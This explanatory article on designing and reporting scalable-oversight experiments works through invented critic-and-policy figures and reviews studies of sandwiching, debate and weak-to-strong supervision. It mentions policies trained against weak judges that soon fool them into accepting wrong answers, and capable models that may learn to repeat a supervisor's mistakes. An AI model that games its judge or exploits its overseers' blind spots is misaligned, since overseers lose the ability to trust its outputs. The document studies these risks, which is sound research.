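The policy gets 800 of the 1,000 queries right and 200 wrong. The researchers give both models the same database layout, one attempt per question, no tools, and two days of prompt development on separate practice questions. When reviewing, both models see the question and the query but not its result.

For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, the approximate 95% margin of error is

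margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A detection rate of 66% on 200 errors has a margin of error of 6.6 points. The formula for this margin works badly for small groups, so the researchers use a corrected version, the Wilson interval, for each type of error.

| Measure (invented figures) | Policy | Critic | Conclusion from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 30 units | 1 unit | A very weak critic is checking a strong policy |
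| General ability score, with 90% interval | 152 (150–154) | 149 (147–151) | The models are about level |
| Queries solved alone | 80% | 62% | The critic is too weak to check the policy |
| Detection rate on all 200 errors | 50% | 66% | The critic is the better reviewer |
| False-alarm rate on 800 correct queries | 10% | 10% | The models are equally good reviewers |
| Detection: 100 errors in matching records | 46% | 90% | The critic is by far the better reviewer |
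| Detection: 60 errors in calculation | 60% | 60% | There is no gap |
| Detection: 40 missing conditions | 45% (31–60) | 15% (7–29) | The critic is the weaker reviewer |

An error in matching records might attach one shop's sales to another. A missing condition might be a query that forgets to subtract refunds.

Both models reviewed the same 200 errors, so the researchers can count the errors that only one of them caught. The critic alone caught 62 and the policy alone caught 30, which makes the critic's lead (62 − 30)/200, or 16 points. The margin for this difference is

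1.96 × √(62 + 30 − 32²/200) / 200 = 0.09

The critic's lead is therefore probably between 7 and 25 points. It is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

The critic had much less pre-training compute than the policy and solves fewer of the tasks, but it is the better reviewer because it is very good at catching one common kind of error. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about a weak reviewer overseeing a strong model, except on missing conditions, where the evidence is 40 errors.

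The critic currently meets the researchers' rule. A rater who followed every comment would make 148 mistakes, accepting the 68 wrong queries the critic misses and rejecting the 80 correct ones it flags. A rater who accepted every query would make 200 mistakes, and one who followed the policy's review of its own work would make 180.

### Repeat when the policy has had more training

The company then trains the policy on the verdicts of raters who had the critic's comments, and the policy's accuracy rises to 88%. When the researchers repeat the whole test on new questions, the critic's detection rate for each type of error and its false-alarm rate haven't changed.

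| Invented figures, per 1,000 queries | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in matching records | 100 | 10 |
| Errors in calculation | 60 | 30 |
| Missing conditions | 40 | 80 |
| Errors the critic misses | 68 | 81 |
| Correct queries the critic objects to | 80 | 88 |
| Mistakes by a rater who follows every comment | 148 | 169 |
| Mistakes by a rater who accepts every query | 200 | 120 |

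The critic's overall detection rate has fallen from 66% to 32.5%, so it now fails the rule. As in the previous section's example, only the mix of errors has changed. The researchers could give the critic a list of conditions to look for, or ask the raters to check for missing conditions themselves.

One test at the end of training may come too late. In Wang's experiments, the weakest judges accepted many more wrong answers within the first 20 steps of runs that lasted at least 150. Testing at fixed intervals, with more tests early on, would catch this rise.

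The policy's own score can also rise for reasons other than ability. Language models normally choose words partly at random, but an experimenter can make them always choose the most probable word. After 50 steps of training against one judge, Wang's larger policy was 23 points more accurate with random choice and 3.5 points more accurate without it, and the smaller gain could be chance. Wang attributes most of the 23-point rise to the policy's random answers becoming more like its most probable ones. The solving gap would have changed by 23 points or by 3.5, depending on this setting.

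The stopping point in training matters in the same way. Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, stopping at the best point, as judged by the correct answers, raised the performance gap recovered by 15 points compared with training to the end. Overseers of a policy beyond human ability would have no correct answers to use in choosing when to stop, so an author should say which point in training a figure comes from.

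### What to report

| Item | Entry for the invented company |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To predict whether the critic's comments reduce raters' mistakes, with the decision rule as written before testing |
| Versions | Exact name and release date of each model, training checkpoint, total and active parameters |
| Training | Compute ratio of 30 to 1 for the final pre-training runs (estimated); critic fine-tuned on query reviews |
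| Test dates | Models tested 4–6 May; both general scores from the index release of 1 May |
| Conditions | Prompts and the effort spent on them, one attempt, no tools, database layout visible, reasoning setting, random or most probable words |
| Test items | 1,000 questions; 200 natural errors sorted into three types; how the analysts established the right results |
| Results | Every row of the measurement table, with intervals and the number of items behind each |
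| Repeats and changes | Results for the other critics and policies, results after training, and whatever the team decided after seeing data |

Authors most often leave out the item in the last row. Wang wrote a specification for each stage before running it, locked the text so that later changes would be visible, and listed every deviation. The 3.5-fold difference mentioned earlier in how soon two judges were fooled was measured at the threshold Wang had specified in advance, which the strongest judge could barely reach. At a lower threshold, which the paper also reports, the factor was 2.6. Reporting both results lets readers see that the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

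These habits don't remove every doubt, because the paper is a single author's preprint, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang discloses this and describes which checks a person made, which is useful information in a report of this kind.

### Signs of a misleading gap

The order of the models, or the direction of a trend, sometimes changes from one task to another. Burns and colleagues found that, with a given weak supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. A general claim about the gap therefore needs results from at least two different kinds of task.

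If better prompting closes the gap, the gap was largely due to poor elicitation. Suppose the company's researchers tell both models to compare each query with every condition in the question. The critic now catches 17 of the 40 missing conditions instead of 6, and the policy catches 20 instead of 18. If the critic's false-alarm rate hasn't risen, most of its apparent weakness came from its original instructions.

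The benefit of a critic can be sensitive to the prompt. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic raised one judge's score by 14.0 points with the main prompt and by 7.3 with a simpler one.

The third sign is that the gap vanishes or reverses when the experimenter leaves out one group of items. Without the errors in matching records, the company's critic catches 42 of the remaining 100 errors and the policy catches 54, so the critic's 16-point lead becomes a 12-point deficit. Recchia and colleagues found a real effect in only one group of questions. Showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers before a conversation with it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The model was right 75% of the time, and a test on which it was mostly wrong might have shown a clear overall improvement.

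Equal figures in two papers may also come from different scales. Engels and colleagues' gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. Wang's gap is also a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy with an accuracy of 0.33, this formula gives a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. That looks nearly equal to the 400-point gap in the forecasts by Engels and colleagues, but their gap concerns winning votes in a contest between answers, while Wang's compares judging solutions with solving problems. The overseen model is also ahead in the forecasts, whereas the judge is ahead in Wang's pair. Jiang and colleagues use yet another scale, on which ability depends only on accuracy without help. Readers may mistake such gaps for comparable ones when a paper doesn't state what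 each model did to earn its score.

### How well a small model stands in for a person

Most oversight experiments use a small model in place of the human overseer because it is cheap and fast. The results may not apply to people, and the best way to find out is to test people.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. This puts the participants in the position people will be in with more capable systems, and lets researchers check the results against expert ground truth, which won't be available for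 those systems.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter model, using existing answer keys instead of experts. The tasks were the MMLU exam questions and the QuALITY reading test, with a five-minute limit on stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
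| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants talking with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did much better than either did alone. But on MMLU, the gap between people and the model is zero with the plain prompt and 8.4 points with the best one. How people are tested matters as much as how the model is tested, since the gap disappears again if the four participants pool their answers by a weighted vote, which scores 66.0%.

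The choice of participants matters too. For each of two tasks, Bowman and colleagues recruited five participants and dropped one who outperformed the model unaided. The participant dropped from the MMLU group scored 84%, and including that person would have raised the group's average to about 63%, above the plainly prompted model's score. Dropping the two was defensible, since the design requires participants who lack something the model has, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes the experiment less able to show cases where the model's help fails.

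The paper lists several other reasons not to expect the method to work on much stronger models. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't see. They also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Even when the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU.

Participants also behaved in ways that a small model reading a transcript may not. They asked the model they were checking about separate facts before asking for an answer, learned to distrust its arithmetic, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. Such habits could make people better overseers than we would expect from their unaided scores. Other habits make them worse overseers, as in a second study by Recchia and colleagues, where people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them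 even when the answers were wrong.

Burns and colleagues list differences between their experiments and people supervising models more capable than themselves, starting with imitation. A future model that has read vast amounts of human text may easily predict what a human supervisor would say, and learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The student models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, so results with small supervisors may be too optimistic.

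The second difference is that the students had probably seen human answers to similar tasks during pre-training. Knowledge that no person has ever written down may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models, using an old one to supervise newer ones that had learned from images without any labels. The students still did much better than their supervisor. The researchers also propose checking whether results would be similar when children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

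A stand-in weak enough to create a very wide gap may be unable to take part in the method, because a critic has to understand its instructions and a rater has to follow the critic's comments. The smallest supervisors in the study by Burns and colleagues could supply labels after fine-tuning, but they could hardly have followed a debate. A small model can fail in an experiment for reasons that wouldn't apply to a human rater, who can read a comment, ask what it means and look something up even when they know much less than the policy.

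This objection has weakened somewhat as small models have improved, and an experimenter can partly avoid it by choosing a harder task instead of a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, 50 percentage points less than the model it judged, and still made good use of the critic. The objection may still hold for some pairs, since the 4-billion-parameter judge gained nothing.

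The company can test how well a small model stands in for its raters, because the raters are ordinary staff. The researchers could have ten raters and the small model judge the same queries with the same comments, then compare which wrong queries each accepts, by type of error. If the small model rejects nearly every query the critic objects to and the raters reject only some, the critic's false alarms will do less damage in practice than in the experiment.

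This comparison needs enough wrong answers to give a precise result. A sample of 100 queries would produce about 20 wrong answers before the extra training, and the margin of error on the share of them accepted would be about 22 points either way. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, wrote in a forum comment that later oversight experiments have lacked the statistical power to detect a problem he worries about, which is arguments whose flaws are hard to find. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to contain such arguments.
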